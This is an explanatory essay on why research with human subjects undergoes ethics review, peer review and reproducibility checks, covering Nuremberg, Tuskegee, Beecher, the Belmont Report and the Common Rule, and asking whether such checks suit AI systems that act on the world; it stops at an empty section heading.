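# Why scientific research is subject to ethics review, peer review and reproducibility standards, and whether the same checks suit AI systems that act on the world

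## What do ethics review, peer review and reproducibility standards check, and why have them?

Researchers who experiment on people, or whose results other people will act on, have to satisfy outsiders at several points in their work. In ethics review, before a study starts, a committee independent of the researcher examines its risks, benefits, consent procedure and choice of participants. In peer review, other specialists assess a grant proposal or a manuscript before someone funds or publishes it. Under reproducibility standards, researchers are expected to share enough of their data, code and method for others to obtain the result again. Ethics review grew largely out of abuses, among them the Nazi camp experiments prosecuted at Nuremberg and the Tuskegee syphilis study, and in the United States its principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979. Some AI systems now run experiments,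 send messages and operate equipment, so the reasons for checking researchers may also apply to them.

Ethics committees deal mainly with interventions. An intervention changes the thing under study, while observation does not. A doctor who tosses a coin to decide which patient gets which drug is intervening, whereas one who compares the drugs by reading old medical records is observing. The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects (Department of Health and Human Services, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021), defines intervention to include physical procedures for gathering information, such as drawing blood, and manipulations of a person or their surroundings for research purposes. Observation can also wrong people by exposing their private lives, so the rule covers research on identifiable records too, though it exempts much observation of public behaviour.

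### One drug study from proposal to hospital

Suppose a cardiologist at a university hospital wants to know whether a new tablet prevents second strokes. The tablet worked in mice, but treatments that work very well in mice often do nothing for people or make them worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* points out. Small human trials followed, phase 1 to find a tolerable dose and phase 2 to look for signs of benefit. The cardiologist now proposes a phase 3 trial, in which 600 stroke patients will be randomly assigned to take the tablet and 600 to take the standard drug.

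She needs funding before she can enroll patients, so she applies to a federal agency. The agency sends her proposal to other specialists, who judge whether the question matters and whether 1,200 patients are enough to answer it. This peer review happens years before there is a paper, and a poor score can end the study.

Next, the ethics committee reviews the plan. Under the Common Rule, it has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the hospital. A member with a conflicting interest may give information but may not take part in the review. To approve the study, a majority of the members present must find, among other things, that the design keeps risks to patients as low as sound science allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge, that the choice of patients is fair, and that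 each patient (or a legal representative) will have the chance to consent. The committee can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and hospital officials cannot overrule a refusal. If a member notices that the plan admits patients with stomach ulcers, who are more likely to bleed, the committee can make the cardiologist exclude them before anyone takes a tablet.

The ethics committee also checks whether a study is scientifically sound. In *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, three bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, argued that a trial too small or too badly designed to answer its question is unethical for that reason alone, because it exposes people to risk without producing anything that could justify the risk.

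The committee, though, reviews a plan. Its members cannot know whether the tablet damages the liver, since the trial exists partly to find that out. They review the trial again at least once a year and can suspend it if it causes unexpected serious harm, and a data and safety monitoring board may follow the results as they come in. Under the text that HHS publishes, committees are not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. They would therefore not count the harm to patients if the tablet's success led hospitals to drop a cheaper drug that suited some of them better. The yearly review ends once only data analysis remains, unless the committee decides otherwise. By then most of the danger to the 1,200 patients has passed, but the people who will take the tablet because of the cardiologist's conclusions have yet to face its risks.

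She sends her conclusions to a medical journal, whose editor asks a few specialists for their opinion. They might notice that she planned to count strokes after two years but reported them after one, or that she claims more than her numbers support. The editor can reject the paper on their advice, but the author can then send it to another journal. Reviewers mostly judge what the author has written down, so they couldn't tell from the manuscript if a nurse had recorded the wrong doses for a month.

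After publication, other people can test the result itself. Scientific fields have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways, but the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent computational results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. A statistician who reruns the cardiologist's code on her data is trying to reproduce the result, and might discover that the code silently dropped forty patients who left the trial early. Rerunning the code would not expose a faulty blood test, because the errors are already in the data. To detect them, a second team has to recruit new patients at other hospitals.

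If the second team finds no benefit, the cardiologist may have made a mistake, or the new patients may differ in some way that nobody knew mattered, which would be a discovery. The National Academies warn that finding out which takes time and resources, and that the answer may be a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. In most of science, nobody is required to do this work, and the people who do it have no power to stop anything.

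Drugs are a partial exception, because a regulator must license a drug before its maker can sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically relied on two trials because two are much less likely than one to mislead by chance. By the usual statistical standard, one trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring an ineffective drug, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, give these figures and then announce, as leaders of the agency, that one trial plus confirmatory evidence will be the norm. They reason that a modern developer usually knows how its drug works in the body, which is itself evidence, and that a single such trial can cost 30 to 150 million dollars. They add that two trials with the same inadequate comparison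 drug can both mislead. This is correct, because the calculation assumes that the trials fail independently, but it is as much a reason to have a different team design the second trial as to skip it. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA can still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial has a weakness.

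Suppose the tablet, now used in hospitals, causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. The chance that none of the 600 trial patients who took it had liver failure is (4,999/5,000)^600, or about 89%, so the ethics committee, the journal's reviewers and the statistician could all have done their work perfectly without seeing a case. Among 50,000 hospital patients who take it, about ten will have liver failure. Only surveillance after licensing, which researchers call phase 4, is likely to find them.

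### The argument from uncertainty

Once doctors know about the one in 5,000, they are dealing with a risk, a possible harm with a probability attached. Before anyone had taken the tablet, they were dealing with uncertainty, because they did not know what it would cause. For some harms, including ones nobody had thought of, they could not have given a reliable probability. Writers on research ethics often use "risk" for both, but the distinction still appears. Emanuel and colleagues describe research as involving uncertainty about the degree of risk, especially in the early phases, and the Common Rule requires consent forms to warn, where appropriate, of risks that are "currently unforeseeable".

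Uncertainty supplies the most general reason for outside checks. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An intervention whose effects are unknown may harm people who did not choose the risk.
2. The person who wants to intervene judges that risk badly, from self-interest and optimism.
3. An independent check finds some of the errors at acceptable cost.
4. So such interventions should be checked.

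The stroke patients signed a consent form accepting the risk, but this only partly answers the opening claim. Some participants, such as children or people who arrive unconscious, cannot choose. Those who can choose rely on what the cardiologist tells them, so her misjudgments become theirs. The later hospital patients had no say in how she ran the trial or analysed its data.

Even researchers of good character may misjudge their own interventions. Emanuel and colleagues argue that interests any decent investigator has, such as finishing quickly, getting funded and advancing a career, may "unwittingly distort" judgment about how to design, run and analyse a study. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the scientists in charge of trials how likely their own trial was to succeed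 on its main outcome, recruit enough patients and finish on time. They compared the forecasts with what happened and found that the investigators were too optimistic. Only 740 people replied, 16.7% of those approached. The study also didn't ask about harm to patients, so it is only indirect evidence that investigators misjudge that danger.

On the other hand, the forecasts behind late-stage trials have been fairly reliable, according to *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*. In several analyses of randomized cancer trials, new treatments were as likely to beat the existing ones as to lose to them, which is roughly what should happen if people start trials when it is unclear which treatment is better. An individual investigator can still be overconfident about her own treatment, even if new treatments across the field win as often as they lose. These trials also took place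 in a system that already had review committees, so the results cannot show how investigators would choose without them.

The argument is weakest on whether an independent check finds enough errors to justify the effort, which is an empirical question. Independence removes one source of error, the wish to see the study go ahead. So the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health, wants a panel with no vested interest to ask whether those running a trial are sufficiently free of bias. But such a panel knows no more than the cardiologist about what the tablet does to the liver. The remedy for that ignorance is to go slowly, with a few volunteers before many and someone watching the results, and the most a committee can do is insist on it.

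The conclusion does not require the same scrutiny for all research. Patients can also die if too much caution keeps a good drug from them. The Common Rule therefore sets stricter requirements for studies with greater likely harm. If the likely harm is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations, one experienced reviewer can often approve the study without a meeting.

On a rival account, the checks exist to protect people's rights rather than to deal with uncertainty. Those rights hold even when the outcome is known. For example, using a patient's blood against her will would wrong her even if it were certain to do her no harm. In *Consent in Clinical Research*, O’Neil (2018) treats whether a study might infringe subjects' rights as the chief consideration in deciding whether it needs consent.

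A more cynical account is that the checks mainly protect institutions from scandal and lawsuits. Some investigators suspect this. In *How to Improve the Implementation of Academic Clinical Pediatric Trials*, they blamed regulatory agencies' inflexibility on an undue fear of liability, and one asked whether the rules existed for the patients' safety or the agencies' own protection.

### What counts as an interventional AI system

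The argument from uncertainty does not depend on the intervention being research or on a human carrying it out. It could therefore apply to an interventional AI system, one whose outputs change things outside itself rather than only informing a person's decisions. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term.

Interventional systems carry out actions themselves. Examples are a program that reads a diabetic patient's glucose level and sets the insulin pump accordingly, a system that chooses chemicals and mixes them with a laboratory robot, and software that places orders with suppliers. Systems are not interventional if they only inform a person, for example by displaying a suggested dose for a nurse to accept or reject, giving a chemist a list of promising mixtures, or forecasting next month's stock for a manager.

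Whether a system is advisory or interventional depends on how people use it as well as how engineers built it. A nurse who accepts every suggested dose without reading it has turned an advisory program into an interventional one. Purpose doesn't affect this definition, but it is central to the Common Rule, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that tests the insulin program in a federally funded study needs an ethics committee's approval. If the hospital uses the program only to treat its patients, the rule does not apply, even if the pump and the patients are the same.

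## What did Nuremberg and Tuskegee show about leaving researchers to judge themselves?

The argument from uncertainty depends on researchers being bad judges of the dangers of their own experiments. The survey of over-optimistic trial leaders is only weak evidence for this. Much stronger evidence comes from experiments that doctors ran in the twentieth century without needing an independent body's approval, although a lot of it points to faults worse than optimism.

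### The Doctors' Trial and the Nuremberg Code

In December 1946, an American military court at Nuremberg began trying 23 people, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture in experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. At Dachau, doctors had exposed prisoners to the thin air of high altitudes, to freezing cold and to seawater to learn how to protect German airmen and soldiers. Experiments in the camps killed more than 1,000 people. The court convicted 16 defendants and acquitted seven, as Shuster recounts in *Fifty Years Later* (1997). It sentenced seven of the 16 to death, five to life imprisonment and four to between 10 and 25 years in prison.

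The defence lawyers argued that the state had ordered the experiments and that the state's good came before the individual's. They also said their clients had only done what researchers elsewhere did. American doctors had infected prisoners in Illinois with malaria, and no settled rule separated lawful experiments from unlawful ones.

The comparison with American experiments on prisoners embarrassed the prosecution, because its first witness on medical ethics accepted it. Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and historian, said the American experiments were wrong too, since prisoners were in a forced situation and could not volunteer. The prosecution then turned to Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist, who replied that prisoners in a democracy could refuse without fear. Ivy presented three principles, beginning with consent. The American Medical Association had adopted them, and he said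 they reflected common practice. Under cross-examination, he admitted that no written principles had existed in the United States or elsewhere before December 1946, and that the association had drawn up its own for the trial.

In their verdict of August 1947, the judges set out ten points of their own, which became known as *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The code accepts that some experiments on people are ethical if researchers keep them within "reasonably well-defined bounds".

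Two of the points give the subject power over the experiment. The subject's voluntary, informed consent is "absolutely essential" (point 1), and a subject who cannot bear to go on may end the experiment (point 9). Three points concern whether the experiment is worth doing. It must promise results for the good of society that no other method can supply (point 2), build on animal experiments and knowledge of the disease (point 3), and carry no more risk than the importance of the problem warrants (point 6). The remaining five limit the harm. Researchers must be scientifically qualified (point 8), avoid unnecessary suffering (point 4) and prepare for even remote dangers (point 7). They must not begin if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the physicians are also subjects (point 5), and they must stop if continuing is likely to injure or kill the subject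 (point 10).

The judges took much of their wording from Ivy and from Leo Alexander, another physician who helped the prosecution, but they themselves added the subject's right to withdraw. According to Shuster, Ivy and Alexander still thought of the researcher as a doctor whom the patient can trust. But a researcher's main aim is to test a hypothesis, which may not be best for the patient.

Even so, the Code left researchers to check themselves. Anyone who starts, directs or takes part in an experiment must personally ensure that the consent is sound, and the scientist in charge decides whether the danger has become too great. No committee reviews the plan beforehand, so the only outside check is a court's judgment afterwards. There has been no international trial on human experimentation since Nuremberg, according to an essay on Medical Xpress (2024). The World Medical Association adopted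 its own code, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. In 1975 it added a duty to consult an ethics committee, according to *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931* (Moll and Krischel, 2023), a history of informed consent in Germany.

### The rules Germany already had

Ivy was wrong to concede that there were no written rules before 1946. Prussia had issued some in 1900, after a scandal over Albert Neisser, the dermatologist who discovered the gonorrhoea bacterium. Neisser had injected eight healthy people with a serum he hoped would work against syphilis, and four of them later developed the disease. One of his assistants said the researchers had left alone anyone who expressly refused, but that Neisser must have known that telling people the whole truth would get them nowhere. A disciplinary court fined Neisser 300 marks, and he became a full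 professor a few years later.

The Prussian directive told the heads of clinics that any intervention not meant to diagnose, heal or immunize required the person's clear consent, after a proper explanation of the possible harm. It ruled out such interventions on minors. Moll and Krischel note that the directive did not prevent further scandals. Paul Ehrlich, for example, had a new syphilis drug tried on several hundred patients without first getting their consent.

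A worse disaster led to stricter rules. Between December 1929 and April 1930, 251 newborns in Lübeck swallowed a new tuberculosis vaccine, and 72 died of tuberculosis, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. (Moll and Krischel put the deaths at 77.) The laboratory had handled live tuberculosis bacteria without clearly separating them from the vaccine, and nobody had tested the vaccine on animals first. Albert Calmette, one of its inventors, had presented it as routine treatment, past the experimental stage, so the parents did not have to be told about its risks.

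In February 1931, the German interior minister issued the *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation*. They applied to new treatments and to experiments whose effects doctors could not sufficiently evaluate from existing experience, so uncertainty was the reason for special care. They banned experiments without consent, experiments on dying people and any experiment that endangered a child. Doctors had to do animal tests first and could not exploit social hardship to try out a new therapy. Moll and Krischel think the guidelines went further than the Nuremberg Code in their attention to people's social circumstances.

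The guidelines formally remained in force until 1945, throughout the camp experiments. They made the physician in charge responsible for a new treatment and required a report stating that the patient had consented. But they named no outside reviewer and no penalty, so doctors were left to judge their own compliance.

Enforcement would probably not have saved the prisoners at Dachau, because the government that would have done the enforcing wanted the experiments, and an ethics committee answerable to it would hardly have refused. Ehrlich's patients are better evidence for enforcement, because he worked in peacetime under a government that had no such programme. His case suggests that a written rule achieves little if the only person checking compliance is the one it is meant to restrain. Dachau shows that the checker must also be independent of whoever wants the results.

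### Tuskegee

In 1932, the US Public Health Service began studying how syphilis progresses without treatment. Its doctors enrolled 600 poor Black men, most of them sharecroppers, around Tuskegee, Alabama. Of these men, 399 had syphilis, and the other 201 served as a control group. The doctors planned to follow the men for six months to a year and then treat those who had the disease. When the money for treatment ran out, they continued the study without treating them, and it lasted 40 years.

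The Tuskegee doctors never told the men that they had syphilis. They said they were treating "bad blood", a local name for several illnesses, and offered free medical care, hot meals and money for burial. They gave the men placebos and passed off diagnostic tests as therapy. They also sent a letter headed "Last Chance for Special Free Treatment" to get the men to come in for painful spinal taps, which were purely for research.

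Medical textbooks in 1932 already recommended treating all syphilis, although the available drugs were toxic and only mildly effective. The Tuskegee doctors withheld those drugs, and they also withheld penicillin, which was the standard treatment by 1947. During the Second World War, 256 of the infected men registered for the draft and army doctors ordered them to get treated, but the Public Health Service had them excused. One of its doctors then asked what to do about a man from the control group who had since caught syphilis. Raymond Vonderlehr, who had directed the study on site, replied that such men had "lost their value to the study" and that there was no reason not to treat them.

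The Tuskegee researchers published their first clinical data in 1934 and their first major report in 1936, and kept publishing in medical journals. Any physician who read the articles could learn that the men had gone untreated for decades. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a doctor four years out of medical school, read one and wrote to its authors, accusing them of unethical conduct. One of them filed the letter with a note that she would not reply. Publication exposes a study to criticism, but it gives readers who object little power to stop the research.

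Complaints from inside the government did not stop the Tuskegee study either. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, wrote to the head of its venereal disease division in 1966. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which had taken over the study, answered that the study had to continue until all the men had died and been autopsied. In 1969, an official panel reviewed the study and let it continue. The CDC also obtained the support of local chapters of the American Medical Association and of the National Medical Association, which represents Black physicians. It therefore had outside approval, but only from other doctors.

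Buxtun finally went to the press, and the Associated Press broke the story on 25 July 1972. It was on the front page of the New York Times the next day. After the public outcry, the government appointed a new panel, which found that the men had not known the study's purpose and that it had no medical justification. The study ended that November. Doctors had learned nothing decisive about syphilis since the earlier panel let the study continue in 1969, but officials now had to answer to people outside medicine.

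By then 28 of the men had died of syphilis and 100 of related complications, 40 of their wives had caught it, and 19 of their children had been born with it. In 1974 the government settled a lawsuit for $10 million and free medical care for survivors and their families. Congress also passed the National Research Act that year, creating the commission that wrote the Belmont Report.

The study was poor science too. Many of the men had received some treatment, from the study's doctors early on or from others later, so it was not a study of untreated syphilis. Austin Deibert, a Public Health Service doctor, pointed this out while the study was running. Emanuel and colleagues hold that bad design alone makes research on people unethical, and by that standard the study should have stopped for this reason too.

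Some doctors resented the wave of accusations that followed such revelations. Ingelfinger, in *The Unethical in Medical Ethics*, complained of a "cavalier and often imitative disposition" to accuse. The Tuskegee doctors can be faulted even by the standards of 1932, when they began work, so it is no defence that standards had changed by 1972. The textbooks of 1932 called for treatment, Prussia had required consent for such research since 1900, and the doctors would not have needed to lie to the men if they had thought the men would agree.

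### Beecher's 22 examples

In 1966, an American doctor could still believe that abusive research was something Nazis did, but Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, made this view very hard to hold. Jay Katz, a physician who taught law at Yale, later observed that the Western world had at first dismissed the Nuremberg Code as a code for barbarians that ordinary doctors didn't need.

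Beecher first went public in 1965, when he told a meeting of journalists about 18 studies he considered unethical. He said such breaches were "almost, one fears, universal". The next day two other doctors, one of them a Harvard colleague, held a press conference to accuse him of "gross and irresponsible exaggeration", according to the American College of Surgeons (2022). The Journal of the American Medical Association rejected a longer version of the talk, but the New England Journal of Medicine published a revised version with 22 examples in June 1966 as "Ethics and Clinical Research".

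In some of these studies, researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis and injected live cancer cells into people without their knowledge, according to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017). *The Ethics of Human Experiments*, a 1966 news report, describes another study, of typhoid patients in the Philippines. Doctors gave chloramphenicol, by far the best drug for typhoid, to 251 charity patients, of whom 20 died, and deliberately withheld it from 157 others, of whom 36 died. At the treated patients' death rate of about 8%, 12 or 13 of the 157 would have died, so about 23 people seem to have died for the sake of the comparison.

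Beecher named nobody, but the researchers worked at renowned universities and published in the world's leading journals, as Harkness, Lederer and Wikler point out in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*. No dictatorship had ordered their work. The historian David Rothman, quoted in Proto (2011), thought Beecher's most important conclusion was that such practices "represented the mainstream of science". A list of 22 cases cannot show how common the practices were, so Beecher's critics may have been right that "universal" was an exaggeration. But the cases do show that a good reputation, a respected institution and publication in a leading journal did not guarantee that a researcher had treated people decently.

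Beecher himself did not want ethics committees. He doubted that patients could ever give fully informed consent, and he argued that the best protection was an intelligent, conscientious and compassionate investigator. His argument has some merit, since the investigator sees the patients every day and a committee works mostly from documents. But his own evidence counts against it, because the investigators in his examples were considered responsible by their colleagues. Beecher also admitted that some past work in his own laboratory was open to ethical criticism. If someone as conscientious as Beecher recognized this only in hindsight, it is hard to see how patients could have relied on an investigator's conscience alone.

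### How much does uncertainty explain?

The argument from uncertainty is about harms that researchers cannot foresee, so it does not explain what went wrong in these cases. In nearly all of them there was something the doctors did not know, but a doctor can be uncertain about the answer to a scientific question and still be certain that finding it will hurt someone. The doctors at Dachau wanted to know how best to save airmen from the cold, and they knew that they were torturing people. The Tuskegee doctors wanted to know how syphilis progresses over a lifetime and whether it affects Black people differently. They knew that syphilis can kill and, for the last 25 years of the study, that penicillin was the standard treatment. The doctors in the Philippines withheld a drug because they wanted to see what would happen without it.

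Conflict of interest explains more, because the researcher gets the discovery while the subject bears the harm. Albert Moll, a Berlin neurologist, wrote in 1899, during the Neisser affair, that a doctor who serves only the scientific problem easily comes to neglect the patient's welfare. Vonderlehr defended keeping the Tuskegee men from treatment by arguing that medicine would have few other chances to do such a study. He may have been right, but that did not justify denying the men treatment.

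The choice of subjects also suggests contempt. They were prisoners, prostitutes, charity patients, disabled children and poor Black farmers. German doctors had a Latin term, *corpora vilia*, or worthless bodies, for patients they thought suitable for experiments. Ignorance of an intervention's effects cannot explain this pattern, because a doctor is just as ignorant whether the patient is rich or poor. Researchers may have chosen poor patients partly because they filled the hospital wards and were easy to find, but these patients were also less able to refuse or complain.

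Finally, the researchers often expected their subjects to object and took care that they could not refuse. Neisser's assistant admitted that telling the whole truth would have defeated the purpose, and the Tuskegee doctors advertised spinal taps as free treatment. Beecher likewise inferred that American patients would not have been available if they had been "truly aware" of how doctors would use them.

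Ethics review can prevent deliberate harm, while a criminal court acts only after the damage is done, if it acts at all. Neisser was only fined, and Beecher left out the researchers' names to spare them criminal proceedings. A defender of the argument from uncertainty could reply that deliberate harm is a matter for the criminal law, since Nuremberg was a murder trial, and that ethics review is for honest researchers who face the unknown. But someone who examines a plan beforehand can refuse to let doctors deceive patients or withhold a known cure without relying on any argument about uncertainty.

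In some of the cases, the researchers did not know what their experiments would do. Nobody in Lübeck meant to give babies tuberculosis, and an outsider who insisted on animal tests might well have prevented it. Neisser could not have known that his serum would fail, and he remained convinced that the prostitutes among his subjects had caught syphilis in the "normal" way. In one of Beecher's examples, surgeons operating on children's hearts also removed the thymus from 11 of 18 children to see whether skin grafts would take better. The long-term effects of losing the thymus were unknown, and the grafts took no better.

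The dispute over Beecher's most contested example is almost entirely about when researchers knew that penicillin prevented rheumatic fever. Researchers had withheld penicillin from 109 US servicemen with streptococcal throat infections, which can lead to rheumatic fever and heart disease. Two of the men developed acute rheumatic fever, as did at least 25 of the 500 men in a related study. Beecher wrote that penicillin was known to prevent this. Charles Rammelkamp, who led the research, objected that nobody knew it when he began in early 1949. He said he had to continue until 1953 because another investigator claimed that penicillin was not the answer.

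Rammelkamp had a good case for 1949. It was weaker after May 1950, when *Prevention of Rheumatic Fever* (1950), a preliminary report, reported that prompt treatment with penicillin had prevented the disease. One preliminary report can be wrong, so some doubt was still reasonable. But at some point between 1950 and 1953, the evidence made withholding the drug indefensible, and a researcher who has spent years on a study is badly placed to judge when. The argument from uncertainty works best for this kind of decision, but it still would not excuse the researchers for failing to ask the men.

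Who should check research depends on why it needs checking. If the only danger were that researchers do not know enough, a panel of other specialists would be sufficient. But many physicians backed the Tuskegee study even though they knew that penicillin treats syphilis. None of them had to get the agreement of the men in the study, or of anyone appointed to represent the men's interests.

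## What do the Belmont Report and the rules based on it require?

Congress responded to Tuskegee with the National Research Act, which President Nixon signed on 12 July 1974. The act created a National Commission to work out the ethical principles that should govern research on human subjects. Five of its 11 members were physicians or scientists. The other six were three lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women.

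The commission met monthly for nearly four years. It also spent four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian's Belmont Conference Center, which gave its name to *The Belmont Report* of 18 April 1979. The report offers three broad principles rather than regulations, because the commissioners thought that detailed rules like those of the Nuremberg Code often failed to cover complex cases, sometimes conflicted and were hard to interpret. Other people could use the principles to write and criticize rules. The commissioners asked the government to adopt the whole text as policy.

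The principles became a foundation for the Common Rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The health department published the rule in 1991, and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it. They revised it substantially in January 2017, mainly because so much research now used stored data and tissue. Institutions had to comply with the revised version from 21 January 2019. The Belmont Report still has some legal weight, because officials must follow the report's principles when they decide whether the rule covers an activity.

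### Respect for persons, beneficence and justice

Respect for persons means that researchers must let people make their own decisions if they are able to, and protect those who are not. In practice this requires informed consent, which the Belmont Report divides into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

The commissioners considered two standards from ordinary medicine for what researchers should tell subjects, and found both inadequate. The first was to tell them what doctors customarily tell patients, but there is no settled custom for a treatment that nobody yet understands. The second was to tell them what a reasonable patient would want to know, but a volunteer may want to know more, because she takes on risks that her own care does not require. The commissioners suggested the standard of "the reasonable volunteer", who knows that the procedure is unnecessary for her care and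 perhaps not fully understood. A researcher who follows this standard has to tell subjects about the known dangers and about what is still unknown.

Researchers may withhold information from subjects if revealing it would spoil the study. Withholding it must be truly necessary, any undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be a plan to tell the subjects afterwards where appropriate. Researchers may never conceal a risk to get people to cooperate, so the letter that lured the Tuskegee men to their spinal taps would not be allowed.

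Consent is voluntary only if it is free of coercion, which is a threat of harm, and undue influence, which is an excessive or improper reward. An ordinary reward can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable, so the hot meals and burial money at Tuskegee might have counted as undue influence. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, reports that HHS has listed a forthcoming rule to redefine undue influence for vulnerable subjects.

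Beneficence is the duty not to harm people and to produce as much benefit and as little harm as possible. The commissioners saw that "do no harm" is not enough to guide research, because doctors can avoid harmful treatments only if someone finds out which ones are harmful, and finding out may put people at risk.

The corresponding procedure is an assessment of risks and benefits. A "small risk" can mean an unlikely harm or a minor one, so the commissioners wanted committees to judge probability and severity separately. They also wanted committees to check the researcher's estimates against known facts and other studies, which partly corrects for over-optimism. They conceded that committees will rarely have numbers to use. No benefit, however large, can justify brutal or inhumane treatment.

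Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The Belmont Report notes that in the 19th and early 20th centuries, poor patients on public wards served as research subjects while the improved care went mostly to private patients. At Tuskegee, doctors used poor Black men to study a disease that also affects other groups. Researchers must therefore select subjects fairly. A committee should ask whether the researchers chose a group for reasons related to the scientific problem or because its members were easy to find and manipulate.

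The principles can conflict. At Nuremberg, Leibbrand and Ivy had disagreed about whether the Illinois prisoners whom doctors infected with malaria could really volunteer. The commissioners thought a single principle, respect for persons, supported both sides. People should not lose the chance to volunteer because they are in prison, but prison may subtly push them into a study they would refuse outside.

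Suppose Ivy was right, and a prisoner understands the malaria experiment and freely wants to join. Respect for persons is then a reason to let him, and so is beneficence if the knowledge could save many lives, but justice is still a reason not to. When a study is risky and offers its subjects no treatment, the commissioners wanted researchers to recruit less burdened people first, unless the study concerns the burdened group's own condition. Malaria has nothing to do with being in prison, so the researchers should have asked free people first.

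The commissioners did not rank the principles and admitted that these could not always resolve a problem "beyond dispute". Two conscientious committees could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same prisoner. HHS has reduced committees' discretion by adding separate rules for research with prisoners, with children, and with pregnant women, fetuses and newborns.

### The line between practice and research

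The National Research Act also required the commission to consider the boundary between research and ordinary medicine. The Belmont Report defines practice as interventions designed solely to help a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to generalizable knowledge. Under the report, any activity that contains an element of research should undergo review.

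Suppose a surgeon invents a new way to repair a torn tendon and uses it because she thinks it is the best option for her patient. This is practice, however radical the operation. If she assigns her next 40 patients at random to the old repair or the new one and compares the results, she is doing research. The research needs review because she now aims to learn which repair works better as well as to help each patient. These aims can conflict, since a patient might do better with the repair he was not assigned.

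If uncertainty is the reason for ethics review, this line is in an odd place. The first patient to have the new repair faces more uncertainty than the fortieth, but an ethics committee reviews only the later patients' treatment. The commissioners partly met this objection by saying that radically new procedures should be formally researched early on, and they made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on it.

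The Lübeck disaster shows why that advice matters. Doctors there gave babies the tuberculosis vaccine to protect them, not to test a hypothesis, and the commissioners classed vaccination as practice rather than research. An ethics committee on the Belmont model might never have seen the plan unless someone had insisted that such a new vaccine needed a formal study.

### One protocol under the Common Rule

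Suppose a sleep researcher with a federal grant wants to know whether a stimulant reduces the mistakes nurses make at night. She plans a survey, a blood study and a drug trial, and the Common Rule treats each differently.

In the survey, she asks 500 nurses how they stay awake and records no names. The survey is exempt from the rule because nobody could readily identify the nurses from her records. If she recorded names, along with answers that could get nurses fired, the survey could still be exempt, but only after a limited review of how she protects their privacy.

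She then wants small blood samples from 30 healthy nurses after a night shift. Small blood samples from healthy adults are on HHS's list of procedures that qualify for expedited review. If the risk is no more than minimal, the committee's chair or an experienced member can approve the study alone, but only the full committee can reject it.

The drug trial goes to a meeting of the full committee. The researcher will keep 160 nurses awake for a night on a simulated ward, where they prepare doses for mannequins. Half will take the stimulant and half a placebo. The committee can approve the trial only if it meets all the criteria in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018):

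1. *The study minimizes risks to subjects.* Its methods must fit sound research design and, where appropriate, use procedures that the subjects are undergoing anyway. The committee makes the researcher exclude nurses with heart disease and pay for taxis home.
2. *The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge.* The nurses gain nothing for their own health, so the knowledge alone must justify the risk.
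3. *The selection of subjects is equitable.* A question about nurses is a good reason to recruit nurses. But the researcher planned to use only trainees, who find it hardest to say no, so the committee tells her to recruit from all grades.
4. *The researcher will seek informed consent.* Ward managers may not recruit their own staff, because a nurse might fear for her job if she refused.
5. *The researcher will document that consent, unless the committee properly waives this.* Each nurse signs a form.
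6. *Where appropriate, someone monitors the data to keep subjects safe.* A doctor checks blood pressure through the night and withdraws any nurse whose reading passes a fixed limit.
7. *Where appropriate, the plan protects privacy and confidentiality.* The hospital, which employs the nurses, never learns who made which mistake.

If some subjects are vulnerable to pressure, the study also needs extra safeguards for them.

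A committee can sometimes waive consent. If the researcher wanted to study ten years of error records that named nurses, many of the nurses would have left and be hard to trace. The Congressional Research Service gives three conditions for a waiver: the research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study must be impracticable without the waiver.

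If the researcher added four more hospitals, one committee would normally review the trial for all five, because the Common Rule requires this of most federally funded studies in the United States. The FDA, which has its own rules for trials of drugs and devices, proposed the same requirement in 2022. HHS said in June 2026 that the FDA would keep working on the proposal, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026).

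The Common Rule might not apply if a private company paid for the survey. JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* uses the term "unregulated research" for studies that have no federal support and fall outside the FDA's rules, although state laws and institutional policies still apply to them.

### Why committees must ignore long-range effects

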